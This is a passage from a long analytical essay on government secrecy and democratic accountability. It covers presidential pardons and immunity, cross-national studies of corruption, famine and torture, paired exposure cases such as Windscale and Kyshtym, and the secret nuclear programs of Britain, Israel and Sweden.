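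Presidents can protect people afterwards with pardons, even before anyone has charged them. IBTimes UK's *'I'd Do It'* explains that a pardon covers only past federal crimes and does not stop state prosecutions, civil lawsuits or congressional investigations. Joe Biden pardoned several officials and relatives in advance in January 2025, saying he feared that Trump's government would prosecute them for political reasons. Trump had issued about 220 individual pardons in his second term before he signed 63 more pardons and commutations on 3 December 2026. He had also given a blanket pardon to more than 1,500 people charged over the 2021 attack on the Capitol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump signs 63 pardons and commutations* (2026). In November 2025 he pardoned Rudy Giuliani and others who helped him contest the 2020 election. The Week's *A running list of the US government figures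 Donald Trump has pardoned* calls these pardons mainly symbolic because none of the recipients faced federal charges.

Few of these pardons had anything to do with secret programs. Trump's promises of future pardons may matter more. The Daily Beast's *Trump Reveals Shock Sweeping Pardon Plan for His Goons* reports that when asked in November 2026 whether he would pardon staff who faced prosecution, he said "I'd do it". Hindustan Times' *Trump may pardon administration officials before leaving office* notes that when he discussed the idea with *Time* shortly before, he had named no recipients and made no final decision. A president cannot pardon a crime before it is committed, but an aide who trusts the promise can commit one and expect a pardon later.

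Under the state-secrets privilege, the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and the judge may dismiss a victim's lawsuit if it cannot continue without that evidence. Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, sued after the CIA mistook him for a terrorist and held him in Afghanistan for about four months. American courts dismissed his case under the privilege, and in 2007 the Supreme Court declined to hear it. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights published a detailed account of what had happened to him and ordered Macedonia, whose police had handed him over, to pay him €60,000. The privilege does not stop every case. In 2017 two psychologists who had designed the CIA's methods settled a lawsuit brought by two former prisoners and the family of the man who died in 2002.

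The Supreme Court further protected presidents in *Trump v. United States* (2024), which arose from Trump's attempts to stay in office after the 2020 election. The Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, such as pardons. For other official acts they have at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the case would not intrude on the functions of the presidency. They have no immunity for private acts. But judges may not consider a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official. If a president ordered secret surveillance, for example, judges could not consider whether he wanted to catch spies or watch a rival.

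The majority in *Trump v. United States* reasoned that the threat of prison would make presidents too cautious, deterring lawful decisions as well as unlawful ones. Justice Sotomayor (2024) called the immunity "utterly indefensible" in her dissent and pointed out that the Constitution does not mention it. A law review article, *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026), argues that the ruling also conflicts with history and with what earlier presidents believed. The president's subordinates do not share his immunity, but he can pardon them.

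### Disgrace, new laws and caution

Defenders of democratic accountability can reply that prison is the wrong test because officials also fear disgrace. The deterrence condition can include both. Suppose prison would be a loss of ten times G to an official and has a 5% chance of following exposure, while disgrace would be a loss of twice G and has a 50% chance. With q at 0.8, his expected loss is 0.8 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.5 × 2), or 1.2 times G. This is enough to deter him, and disgrace accounts for two-thirds of it. If only a quarter of exposed officials suffered disgrace, the expected loss would fall to 0.8 times G and he would go ahead.

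These officials' later careers suggest that disgrace is often mild. Elliott Abrams, who pleaded guilty over Iran-Contra, later worked for George W. Bush and Trump, and Poindexter ran a Pentagon research office. Gina Haspel, who had run a secret CIA prison and drafted the order to destroy the tapes, became the agency's director in 2018. When Barrionuevo went to prison, Felipe González, prime minister during the GAL killings, accompanied him to the gate.

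A better test is whether the practices stopped.

| Practice | Main period of exposure | When it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Torture in Algeria | 1955–1958 | 1962, when the war ended |
| GAL killings | 1987–1995 | 1987 |
| Arms sales to Iran | November 1986 | Late 1986 |
| CIA's harsh interrogations | 2002–2005 | Last known use in 2007, banned in 2009 |

Exposure ended the arms sales almost at once, before any trial. In Algeria it achieved little, because the government thought it needed the army's methods to win the war. The GAL stopped before most of the truth came out. By then France had begun to expel ETA suspects, which removed much of the reason for the group. Every conviction came after these practices had stopped, so no prosecution can have ended them, and the cases show little about how well punishment would have worked.

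The CIA's record is the best evidence that officials become cautious. The agency suspended its harsh methods in 2004, after a critical internal report and the withdrawal of a legal memo, and again after Congress restricted interrogation in December 2005. Its officers clearly feared prosecution, and this restrained them even though none had yet been prosecuted for following the memos. But both times, the agency resumed the methods once government lawyers approved them again.

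New laws can make such cover harder to provide. Since 1991 a president has had to approve covert actions in writing and cannot approve them retroactively, as Reagan had tried to do for an arms shipment to Iran. According to Good Authority, after the Senate summary appeared, the CIA's director, John Brennan, declined to say whether a future president might order brutal interrogations again, and Feinstein thought one could. In 2015 Congress passed a law limiting interrogators to the methods in the Army field manual. The CIA is not known to have tortured anyone since, but a president determined to bring torture back could still ask the Office of Legal Counsel for a secret opinion that the law does not bind him.

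## Democracies and autocracies compared

A defender of secret government can argue that democracies handle secret abuses better than autocracies do, even if exposure often comes late and seldom leads to punishment. Nobody can test this directly, because no state publishes a full list of its secret programs. Researchers have instead compared countries on corruption, famine and repression, which governments also try to hide. Another approach is to compare how long similar secrets lasted in democracies and autocracies.

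### Press freedom and corruption

Weder and Brunetti, in *A free press is bad news for corruption*, found in their main analysis of 68 countries that those with a freer press were less corrupt. Where press freedom was one standard deviation higher (roughly the distance of a typical country from the average), corruption was 0.4 to 0.9 points lower on a scale from 0 to 6. They calculated that Nigeria would be no more corrupt than Belgium if it had Norway's press freedom. Corrupt governments may also restrict the press, which would produce the same pattern, but they offered evidence that press freedom was the cause.

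Lindstedt and Naurin (2005), in *Transparency and Corruption*, thought this too optimistic. In their model, an official weighs a bribe against the risk of a sanction, as in the deterrence condition for secret abuses. Transparency makes information available, but it deters the official only if many people also take the information in and somebody can act on it. Across 107 countries, they found that press freedom greatly reduced corruption where elections were fairly free and the population was educated, but had almost no effect where neither was true. After allowing for the quality of Nigeria's elections, they estimated that Norway's level of press freedom would have moved Nigeria from 108th to 81st in the corruption ranking, next to Albania, rather than to Belgium's 26th. That estimate was so uncertain that Nigeria might not have moved at all.

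The result supports the idea that each step in accountability depends on the others. It may also explain why the political scientist Daniel Treisman found that free elections reduced corruption only after about 40 years. Starke, Naab and Scherer later used data from 157 countries between 2003 and 2013 and again found less corruption where the media were freer.

All these studies rely on ratings of how corrupt a country seems. Scandals reported by a free press probably make a country seem worse, so the true effect of press freedom may be larger than estimated. But bribery is easier to expose than most secret programs, since everyone who pays a bribe is a potential witness.

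### Famine

The economist Amartya Sen claimed that no famine with many excess deaths has ever occurred in a democracy. A free press warns the government early, and voters can remove a government that ignores the warning. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025) compares famines with ratings of freedom of expression and finds the clearest association for the deadliest famines, above all that of 1958–62 in China, where local officials reported harvests that did not exist.

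A separate World Peace Foundation analysis of Africa since independence found that 13 famines and severe food crises, or 59% of the total, occurred in closed autocracies, which hold no meaningful elections. That percentage is hard to interpret by itself because closed autocracies governed much of the continent for decades and would have had many of its famines even if regime type made no difference.

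Critics of Sen usually cite Bihar, an Indian state where people starved in 1966 and 1967 although India was a democracy and newspapers covered the crisis. Rubin (2009) used the case in *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* to question whether democracy protects people from famine at all. Plümper and Neumayer (2007) argued in *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid* that a government seeking to maximize its support may rationally do little if the hungry are few and politically weak. They tested this on 130 developing countries and, according to The Journalist's Resource, found that democracy significantly reduced deaths from famine but did not rule them out, and that international food aid seemed to matter even more.

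Sen's claim about famine is good evidence about harms that many citizens suffer themselves, because people know they are starving without a leak, and in a large famine millions of them can vote. The foreign victims of a covert operation are in a weaker position than the people of Bihar were, because they cannot vote in the country that carried it out.

### Repression and torture

Repression means that a government kills, tortures, imprisons or silences people under its rule. Davenport (2007) compared 137 countries from 1976 to 1996 and found less repression in democracies, especially those with competitive elections and high participation. Democracy reduced violence against people more than it reduced restrictions on speech and assembly.

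Democracy seems to reduce repression only when it is fairly complete. *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights* (Davenport and Armstrong, 2004) found that small improvements in democracy made no difference to repression below a certain level, but above it repression fell roughly in line with further improvements. *Peace by Piece* (Armstrong and Davenport) examined the parts of democracy separately in 144 countries and concluded that no single institution could do much alone. *The Promise of Democratic Pacification* (Davenport) found that the process of democratization tended to increase repression.

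Violent conflict can cancel out democracy's effect on torture. Courtenay Conrad and Will Moore reported in *What Stops the Torture?* (2010) that a state whose agents tortured in one year had a 93% chance of torturing in the next. States facing violent opposition rarely stopped. Once the violence ended, states with a free press and broad voting rights were considerably more likely to stop. This fits France's war in Algeria, where newspapers exposed the torture years before the war ended but did not stop it.

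Davenport and Appel (2022), in *Book Talk*, described their study of 250 cases of severe repression between 1976 and 2006. Sanctions, treaties, military intervention and foreign condemnation mostly failed to end the repression, while a move to electoral democracy helped. They think leaders who have started a violent campaign stop listening to anyone outside a small circle. An exile who reveals an autocrat's secret to foreign newspapers is therefore unlikely to change much at home.

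Democratic scrutiny can also lead officials to change how they torture rather than stop. In *Torture and Democracy* (2007), Darius Rejali traced the history of "clean" methods, such as electric shocks, forced standing and near-drowning. These cause great pain but leave few marks, so victims have trouble convincing a judge or a newspaper. Rejali found that police and soldiers in democracies had pioneered or spread many of these methods, and argued that interrogators turned to them because reporters, courts and human rights groups were watching.

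Conrad, Hill and Moore (2018), in *Torture and the limits of democratic institutions*, found a similar pattern in allegations collected by Amnesty International. Countries with powerful courts had more torture that left no scars. Countries with contested elections had more torture that left scars, which they attributed to voters' fear of the people the police were torturing. This is hard to reconcile with Davenport's finding that electoral competition reduces state violence, though his measure covered killings and other abuses as well as torture.

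### Counting abuses that governments hide

Statistics on hidden abuses have a basic fault. Let A be the number of abuses in a country and d the share that outsiders detect. The number of reports is then

R = A × d

Suppose an autocracy commits 100 abuses and outsiders detect 4% of them, while a democracy commits 20 and outsiders detect half. Researchers would count four abuses in the autocracy and ten in the democracy. The democracy would look two and a half times as abusive, although it committed only a fifth as many abuses.

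Conrad and colleagues tried to correct for this with a model that estimates A and d together and lets d vary by country and year. This is better than treating reports as a complete count, but nobody observes d, so the estimates depend on the model's assumptions about what makes abuses easier to detect. No model can estimate a kind of abuse that outsiders have never detected anywhere.

Comparisons of exposure lags have the same problem, because historians can calculate a lag only after a secret comes out. They know the lag for many Soviet secrets because the Soviet Union collapsed. A list of exposed secrets leaves out whatever surviving autocracies still hide, so it probably makes autocratic secrecy look less durable than it is.

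Some evidence is biased in the opposite direction. After reunification, Germany let people read the files that the East German secret police had kept on them. Few democracies have opened the files of their own intelligence services so widely. Historians may therefore know more about the hidden abuses of a fallen autocracy than about those of a surviving democracy.

### Oversight and success in conflict

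Michael Colaresi, whose case for reviewing secrets afterwards rests on its practical benefits, compared democracies with one another. Colaresi (2012), in *A Boom with Review*, recorded which of them had investigative powers in the legislature, freedom-of-information laws that covered national security, and a free press. He then examined how they fared in international disputes, using a Bradley–Terry model, a method that also suits the ranking of chess players. The model gives each state i a strength, sᵢ, and sets its chance of beating state j at

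P = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

Colaresi found that democracies with strong oversight were more likely to win disputes than democracies without it, and could expect to inflict more enemy casualties. As a hypothetical example, if two states were evenly matched and oversight added 0.5 to one state's log-odds of winning, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 62%.

According to *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018), his 2014 book also found that democracies with more oversight had higher military spending and more public support for military action. He argues that citizens back a secretive government because they expect to see the evidence later, and that this trust lets it spend more and fight better. But his explanation requires democracies with strong oversight to conduct their foreign policy more secretly, and the 2018 article pointed out that nobody had yet shown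 that they do.

These results counter the claim that oversight weakens a country. They are much weaker evidence of accountability, because a government can win a dispute and still hide an abuse. Citizens may even support their government because they expect a later review that nobody will carry out. Hernes observed that oversight committees seldom examine foreign policy, and that politicians and citizens in every democracy often prefer not to know about covert operations.

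### Three pairs of secrets

The table pairs three events that democracies tried to hide, at least in part, with three in the Soviet Union. The second column gives the time until someone, anywhere in the world, published the main facts. Soviet citizens usually waited much longer, until their government admitted what had happened.

| Event | First published | Government admission | Route of exposure | Consequence |
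|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale reactor fire, Britain, 1957 | Within 2 days | Within 2 days, full findings after 30 years | Official announcement | Both reactors closed |
| Kyshtym nuclear waste tank explosion, Soviet Union, 1957 | 19 years | 32 years | Exiled scientist | No public sanction |
| My Lai massacre, by US troops, 1968 | 20 months | 20 months | Veteran, then a reporter | One soldier convicted |
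| Katyn massacre, by Soviet police, 1940 | 3 years | 50 years | Enemy army | Nobody convicted |
| Dugway nerve agent release, United States, 1968 | 8 days | Partial, key study after 30 years | Senator | Limits on open-air tests |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, Soviet Union, 1979 | Under a year | 13 years | Émigré press | Weapons program continued |

The two nuclear accidents happened 11 days apart. On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals, and Soviet officials moved about 10,000 people out of the area over the next two years. The world heard little until November 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in Britain, mentioned the disaster in *New Scientist*. The head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA had held reports of an accident for well over a decade but released them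 only in 1977, after freedom-of-information requests.

At Windscale, a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire on 10 October 1957. The authorities announced the fire and soon banned the sale of milk from nearby farms. But Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, withheld the full report of the official inquiry because he feared its criticisms would endanger nuclear cooperation with the United States. The report became public in 1988. Because the fire affected local farmers, his government could not easily hide it, but it could hide the causes.

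At My Lai, American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 Vietnamese villagers, and the army announced a victory over enemy fighters. Ronald Ridenhour, a soldier who had not been there, heard about the killings from men who had. He wrote to Congress and the Pentagon in March 1969, prompting an army investigation, and the reporter Seymour Hersh published the story that November. Prosecutors charged 26 soldiers, but a court convicted only Lieutenant William Calley, who spent about three and a half years in custody, mostly under house arrest.

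The Soviet secret police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners in 1940, many of them in the forest of Katyn. German troops found graves there and announced the discovery in April 1943, when it suited Nazi propaganda. The Soviet government blamed the Germans until 1990. Democratic governments helped keep the secret while they needed Stalin as an ally. In 1945, an American officer who had been taken to the graves as a prisoner of the Germans wrote a report that blamed the Soviets. An army general marked the report top secret, and it disappeared.

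Anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples, but they could not safely publish them until the 1990s, after Boris Yeltsin had admitted the military's responsibility. In Utah, by contrast, thousands of sheep died near the site of an army nerve agent test, and a senator's office released details of the test eight days after it took place. Congress restricted such tests the following year.

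Insiders objected or kept evidence in both democracies and autocracies. Ridenhour could write to a congressman and live openly in the United States afterwards. The Soviet pathologists had nobody at home to tell, so exposure came through exiles, émigrés and an invading army, and the full facts came out only with Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms or the end of the regime.

The pairs are not perfect matches. Stalin and his colleagues ordered the killings at Katyn, whereas the soldiers at My Lai answered to junior officers, so more people knew about My Lai and were free to talk. The sheep deaths in Utah were also less embarrassing than human deaths would have been. The Soviet Union was an unusually closed autocracy for most of its history.

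Some secrets kept by autocracies have come out much faster when foreigners could find the evidence themselves. Swedish engineers detected radiation from Chernobyl on 28 April 1986, two days after the reactor exploded, and the Soviet government acknowledged an accident that evening. China began detaining very large numbers of Uyghurs in Xinjiang in 2017. By the end of 2019, former detainees, satellite images and leaked Communist Party documents had given outsiders a detailed picture of the camps. That delay was only slightly longer than the one before My Lai became public, though most people in China could not read the reports.

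### Where the democratic advantage is large, and where it is small

In these three pairs, citizens of the democracies learned the main facts about 13 to 48 years sooner than Soviet citizens. Six famous cases cannot give a reliable average, but the gap is too large to attribute to small differences in dates. The gap probably holds for most events that leave many witnesses at home, such as a large accident or a famine. In a democracy, the people affected can talk to reporters, and they or their neighbours can vote.

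The advantage depends on institutions that governments can weaken. In its 2025 index, Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, described the state of the press worldwide as "difficult" for the first time and ranked the United States 57th of 180 countries. If Davenport and Armstrong are right about a threshold, a democracy that falls below it may lose most of the protection at once.

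Democracies expose deep secrets, which outsiders do not suspect, only slightly faster than autocracies do. About 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, where Britain read German codes during the Second World War, but the public did not learn of it until 1974, almost 30 years after the war. That secret was not an abuse, but it shows how long a large group in a democracy can keep quiet. The CIA's MKULTRA experiments lasted 20 years and became public two years after they ended. The FBI's COINTELPRO, a campaign to disrupt American political groups, stayed hidden for 15 years, until burglars stole files from an FBI office in 1971. These lags are similar to the 19 years that passed before Medvedev wrote about Kyshtym.

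Democracies still had an advantage once such secrets came out. The FBI formally ended COINTELPRO within two months of the burglary, and in 1975 Senate investigators began questioning officials about both programs in public. Medvedev's article led to nothing comparable in the Soviet Union. But correction could come too late to help the people harmed. By 1975 the CIA had finished with its subjects and destroyed most of the records.

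## Nuclear weapons programs hidden from cabinets and parliaments: Britain and Israel

Democracies have sometimes ended a secret policy soon after it was exposed, as when the FBI ended COINTELPRO. They have been much less willing to give up nuclear weapons. In Britain and Israel, a few leaders decided to build them without telling parliament or most of their ministers. Both programs eventually came to light, and both countries kept the weapons. Sweden, which debated publicly whether to build a bomb, never built one.

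### Six ministers and the British bomb

During the Second World War, Winston Churchill kept decisions about the atomic bomb largely to himself. In 1944 he refused to tell even the ministers in charge of the army, navy and air force about it. A secret agreement with Franklin Roosevelt required Britain's consent before the United States could use the weapon, and Churchill gave it by initialling a note on 1 July 1945, four days before a general election. The cabinet never discussed the matter. These details come from the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, the historian Peter Hennessy's introduction to a collection of cabinet papers on the bomb. Clement Attlee, Churchill's deputy for much of the war, recalled that he had not known the project was close to success.

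Attlee won that election and at first consulted more widely, through a committee of ministers on atomic energy. In October 1946 two of its members, chancellor Hugh Dalton and trade minister Stafford Cripps, objected that the country could not afford £30–40 million for a plant to enrich uranium. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, replied that Britain had to have a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and he prevailed.

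On 8 January 1947 Attlee convened a different committee, which met only once. According to the British Academy's *Chronology*, from the same collection, he and five other ministers authorized work on the weapon itself, without Dalton or Cripps present. A British government historian writes in *What's the Context?* (2022) that it was "no coincidence" that the spending ministers were absent. Attlee's secrecy therefore removed a check inside the government as well as outside it, because the absent ministers were the most likely to ask whether the bomb was worth the money.

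The public learned of the decision 16 months later. On 12 May 1948 a Labour MP, George Jeger, asked the defence minister, A. V. Alexander, about progress on modern weapons. Alexander replied that all types, "including atomic weapons, are being developed" (Hansard (1948), the official record of Parliament). Jeger asked for more information, and Alexander said that giving any would not be in the public interest. When another MP asked in July 1949 how much more the government would spend on the bomb, Alexander sent him a copy of the earlier answer (Hansard (1949)).

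From May 1948, the British bomb was a shallow secret. The government's answer in Parliament nearly passed Gutmann and Thompson's test, which lets a government hide the details of a policy if it discloses the policy itself. But the answer came after the decision and left out the cost, so MPs could not weigh spending on the bomb against spending on houses or hospitals. Ministers had hidden about £100 million in the estimates, the spending plans that Parliament approves each year. Churchill was amazed to discover this when he returned to office in 1951. He kept the program, announced in February 1952 that Britain would test a bomb, and tested it that October.

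The secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb and then on the British program, passed atomic secrets to Moscow for years before he was exposed in 1950.

### Chevaline

In the 1960s Britain bought Polaris missiles from the United States and put them in submarines. The Soviet Union was meanwhile building defences around Moscow that might shoot the missiles down. Chevaline was a British upgrade to get past these defences. It reduced each missile's load from three warheads to two, toughened the warheads and surrounded them with decoys.

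Ministers began studying such an upgrade in 1967. The Treasury wanted to give up the nuclear force as quickly as possible because the country was in economic trouble, but the public did not hear this argument. Edward Heath and three other ministers approved full development on 30 October 1973, four months before he lost an election. Harold Wilson took office with a Labour government in March 1974, and within five weeks he had approved a nuclear test connected with the upgrade after discussing it with two colleagues.

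Labour's October 1974 manifesto said the party had renounced any move towards "a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons". Six weeks after winning the election, Wilson told the full cabinet about improvements to Polaris that were "relatively cheap" and would not involve new missiles. Some ministers dissented, but the cabinet agreed. The description was literally compatible with the manifesto, since only the front end of the existing missiles was new, but voters would probably not have read the promise that way.

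A minister told the House of Lords in 1982 that the project was estimated to cost £240 million when the government committed most of the funding in 1974 (Hansard (1982)). By 1977 the estimate was £810 million, and James Callaghan, who had succeeded Wilson, decided with a small group of ministers to carry on. By January 1980 it was about £1,000 million. High inflation explains part of the rise, but even in 1972 prices the last figure was £530 million, more than double the original estimate. Most of this real increase had appeared by 1977, three years before Parliament could ask about it.

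Francis Pym, Margaret Thatcher's defence secretary, revealed Chevaline's name and cost in a House of Commons debate on 24 January 1980. He said he believed it was the House's first debate on nuclear weapons for 15 years. William Rodgers, speaking for Labour, complained that people often had to go to Washington to find out what the British government was doing (Hansard (1980)).

Pym also told MPs that the government had not yet decided what should replace Polaris. But according to the British Academy's chronology, a cabinet committee had chosen the American Trident missile seven weeks earlier, on 6 December 1979. Pym could have argued that the choice was not final, because the full cabinet had not approved it and Britain had not agreed terms with the United States. Even so, MPs debated the options without knowing that a small group of ministers had already picked one. Thatcher told the full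 cabinet on 15 July 1980, and the government announced the decision that afternoon because it feared a leak in the *New York Times*.

The January debate ended with a vote of 308 to 52, which the government later cited as support for its nuclear policy. In August an MP pointed out that the motion had only been to adjourn the House, a procedural device for holding a general debate (Hansard (1980)). No motion had mentioned Chevaline or Trident.

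### What Parliament gained from Chevaline

Exposure did not stop Chevaline, and the navy had it in service by the summer of 1982 (Hansard (1983)). The government refused to break down the £1,000 million cost by year because the figures might reveal the scope of the project. It concluded from the cost that a small country should not run a missile system that nobody else uses, so in 1982 it decided to buy the latest version of Trident, which the Americans would also be using.

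Parliament also tried to prevent a repetition. In 1982 the Ministry of Defence agreed to report secret projects costing more than £250 million to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. Within five years the ministry had left out Zircon, a spy satellite, citing national security (Hansard (1987)). A minister later described an arrangement under which the ministry reported the most highly classified projects to the National Audit Office but not to the committee (Hansard (1990)), so auditors could examine a project that no elected member knew about.

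Parliamentary oversight was still poor four decades later. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Scrutiny of sound financial practice across Government* (2024), MPs named the nuclear program and special forces as the two main gaps in their oversight of spending. The Ministry of Defence expected nuclear work to cost £99.5 billion over ten years, 62% more than it had forecast a year earlier. The MPs proposed a new committee to examine secret projects, pointing out that these often go wrong in the same ways as open ones.

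The Public Accounts Committee complained again in June 2026, in *MoD follow-up Spring 2026* (2026). Nuclear work had taken 18% of the defence budget in 2024–25, and the committee called the published information on much of it "too vague to allow Parliament to understand and challenge" the spending, according to West, in *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*. The committee understood that the government had now agreed to create a proper means of scrutiny, which would come 46 years after Pym's speech.

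### Dimona and Israeli ambiguity

Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion started Israel's nuclear program with a few aides, chiefly Shimon Peres, who ran the defence ministry. In 1957 France secretly agreed to supply a large reactor, which was built near Dimona in the Negev desert, and French engineers helped build an underground plant there to extract plutonium. In *Israel and the Bomb* (1998), the historian Avner Cohen describes how Ben-Gurion avoided asking the full cabinet to decide on the project's military purpose. Donations from private donors abroad kept much of the cost out of the state budget. Peres later wrote that these donations had paid for about half of the reactor.

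When American diplomats asked about the building site in 1960, Israelis told them at different times that it was a textile plant and a metallurgical laboratory, according to documents and recollections that the National Security Archive published in 2015. The CIA concluded in December 1960 that it was a reactor, and newspapers soon reported it. On 21 December Ben-Gurion told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that it was a research reactor for peaceful purposes. The site was exposed after about three years, but the official account of its purpose was false.

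John F. Kennedy insisted that American scientists visit Dimona, and they went most years from 1961 to 1969. Israel controlled what they saw, and they never found the underground plant. Cohen believes that Israel had assembled its first crude weapons by the June 1967 war.

In September 1969 Richard Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, met alone at the White House. No record of their conversation has come out, but Cohen and others have reconstructed an understanding from later memos. Under it, Israel would not test a nuclear weapon or announce that it had one, and the United States would stop demanding visits and pressing Israel to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have required it to give up the bomb. Israel said publicly, and still says, that it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. This policy of neither confirming nor denying is known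 as ambiguity. After 1969 it suited both governments, so the Israeli public could not rely on Washington to reveal the truth.

Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, revealed far more than any diplomat had. He secretly took about 60 photographs inside the plant and gave them to the *Sunday Times*, which published his account on 5 October 1986. Experts who studied his evidence estimated that Israel had between 100 and 200 weapons, many more than outsiders had assumed. By then Israeli agents had lured him from London to Rome, drugged him and shipped him to Israel. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, more than 11 of which he spent in solitary confinement. The authorities released him in 2004 but barred him from leaving the country or speaking to foreigners without permission, and they have repeatedly renewed these restrictions.

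Beecher's accurate report on the bombing of Cambodia may have failed because he had no documents. Vanunu had photographs, and Israel's treatment of him made his account more believable. The policy still continued, so lack of proof cannot explain why his disclosure didn't change it. The Knesset did not openly debate nuclear weapons until 2 February 2000, more than 13 years after the disclosure. Issam Makhoul, an Arab member, had petitioned the Supreme Court to force the debate, which lasted less than an hour. Several members walked out, and the minister who replied for the government repeated the standard formula.

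Ambiguity was still Israel's official policy in 2026. Outside researchers usually estimate the arsenal at about 90 warheads. Israel's military censor restricts what local journalists may report about it, so they commonly attribute such facts to foreign sources. In November 2023, Benjamin Netanyahu suspended a minister from cabinet meetings after he called dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza one option. Israelis can discuss the arsenal in general terms, but they cannot find out its size, its cost or the rules for using it, and their representatives can rarely question anyone about these things in public.

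### Sweden's open debate and its hidden research

Sweden's military commander publicly called for nuclear weapons in 1954. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and their women's organization campaigned against the idea. In 1958 parliament agreed to fund research on protecting the country against nuclear attack, but not on building a bomb. This put off the decision whether to build one while opposition grew. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and gave up the option.

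In April 1985 the magazine *Ny Teknik* reported that defence scientists had gone much further than parliament had been told. They had worked on the design of a bomb under the label of protection research, and some of the work had continued until 1972, 13 years before the article appeared. A government inquiry concluded in 1987 that the scientists had stayed within parliament's limits. Some historians disagree, because officials had stretched the word "protection" to cover much of what a bomb designer would need to know.

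Sweden's openness did not prevent hidden research, but it did affect the decision about whether to build a bomb. Building and testing one would have needed far more money than a laboratory could hide, and opponents were already watching for it. Openness was probably not the only cause, since Sweden also faced less danger than Israel, worried about the cost, and had leaders who privately expected American help in a war. An open debate in Israel might well have ended in favour of the bomb.

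### Would voters have approved?

A defender of Attlee or Ben-Gurion can argue that secrecy did little harm because the public would have agreed. The evidence for this is good in Britain. In November 1945 Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told Parliament he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody contradicted him. His own government decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb and announced it in February 1955, three months before an election in which the Conservatives increased their majority. Julian Lewis, a Conservative politician who campaigned for nuclear weapons, says about two-thirds of voters supported deterrence in the 1980s. Polls in Israel have also generally found strong support for keeping the bomb and saying little about it.

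Public support for nuclear weapons does not show that voters would have approved every nuclear project, because ministers also had to decide which weapon to buy, at what price and what to give up for it. A voter in 1974 could have wanted to keep Polaris and still thought Chevaline a waste of money. The navy disliked Chevaline and would have preferred to buy a newer American missile. In the House of Lords in January 1982, a Labour peer cited a Gallup poll showing a large majority against Trident, while the minister claimed that the polls supported the government.

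Approval after the fact is also easier to get. Suppose an upgrade will cost £1,000 million and is worth £600 million to the country. A parliament that knew this at the start should reject it. If parliament finds out after ministers have already spent £800 million, it should approve the remaining £200 million, because finishing the work would still bring the £600 million benefit. Both votes would be reasonable, but only the first would have controlled the spending. Chevaline's development was close to completion when Pym revealed it, so the 308 votes are weak evidence of what MPs would have done in 1973.

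Ministers had a respectable reason for hiding Chevaline, because explaining why they needed it would have revealed to Moscow that Polaris might not get through Soviet defences. This justified keeping technical details secret, and perhaps the project itself for a time. It is harder to see how it justified hiding the cost from every member of Parliament, when a small committee could have examined the spending in private. Lewis gives a less respectable reason for delaying disclosure. He calls it "politically inept" to announce new nuclear weapons long before they are ready, because opponents then have years to campaign.

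Opponents in Britain and Israel had few allies when the truth came out. Labour had funded Chevaline, so its leaders could hardly attack the Conservatives for continuing it. Fred Mulley, one of the former ministers who spoke in the debate, had belonged to Callaghan's small group on replacing Polaris. In Israel the main parties all supported ambiguity, and the United States did not want to reopen the question. Neither program had obvious victims at home who could demand an end to it, and many citizens believed that the weapons protected them. In Sweden, by contrast, opponents had organized inside the governing party when the country had no bomb to defend.

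Britain later showed that a government can seek approval from its cabinet and parliament before building nuclear weapons systems. In December 2006 Tony Blair's full cabinet agreed to build new submarines for Trident, and the government published its reasons the same day. The House of Commons approved the plan in March 2007 by 409 votes to 161, with 88 Labour members against. But ministers had already promised an average of £350 million a year in extra spending on the laboratory that makes the warheads.

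## Decisions that cannot be reversed once they are exposed

When Parliament learned of Chevaline in 1980, it could still have cancelled the project and saved the money not yet spent. Some secret acts leave nothing to cancel by the time the public hears of them. Later review can correct an act only if

E + R < T

where E is the exposure lag, R is the response lag and T is the time from the start of the program until nobody can undo the act. A government that meets this timing condition may still decide to do nothing. If the condition fails, no court, newspaper or inquiry can put the matter right, however good it is.

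The leak formula gives a rough idea of the odds. If insiders leak at an average rate of Np a year, the chance that exposure comes early enough is

1 − exp(−Np(T − R))

when T is longer than R, and zero otherwise. Take the earlier example of 1,000 insiders, in which Np was 0.1, and suppose the government needs two years to respond after exposure. If the act becomes final after ten years, the chance of correcting it in time is 55%. If it becomes final after five, the chance is 26%, and if it becomes final after two, there is no chance at all, even if every insider is eager to talk. Doubling the number of insiders would raise the five-year figure to 45%. A rule that made officials wait three more years before the final step would have exactly the same effect.

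### What makes an act final

Killing is the clearest example of an irreversible decision. The Saville Inquiry cleared the people soldiers shot on Bloody Sunday, but even a faster inquiry could not have brought back those who died. If the killing continues, exposure can still protect future victims, so T has to be calculated for each victim as well as for the program.

Governments also cannot easily undo the knowledge that a secret program produces. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and had taken them apart by 1991, but its engineers still knew how to make them when its president told the public two years later.

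A commitment becomes harder to undo as others invest in it. If an ally has spent billions on a base, the host government can still change its policy, but it may need the ally's consent or have to pay heavily. In such cases, reversal gets more expensive every year rather than becoming impossible at a single date T.

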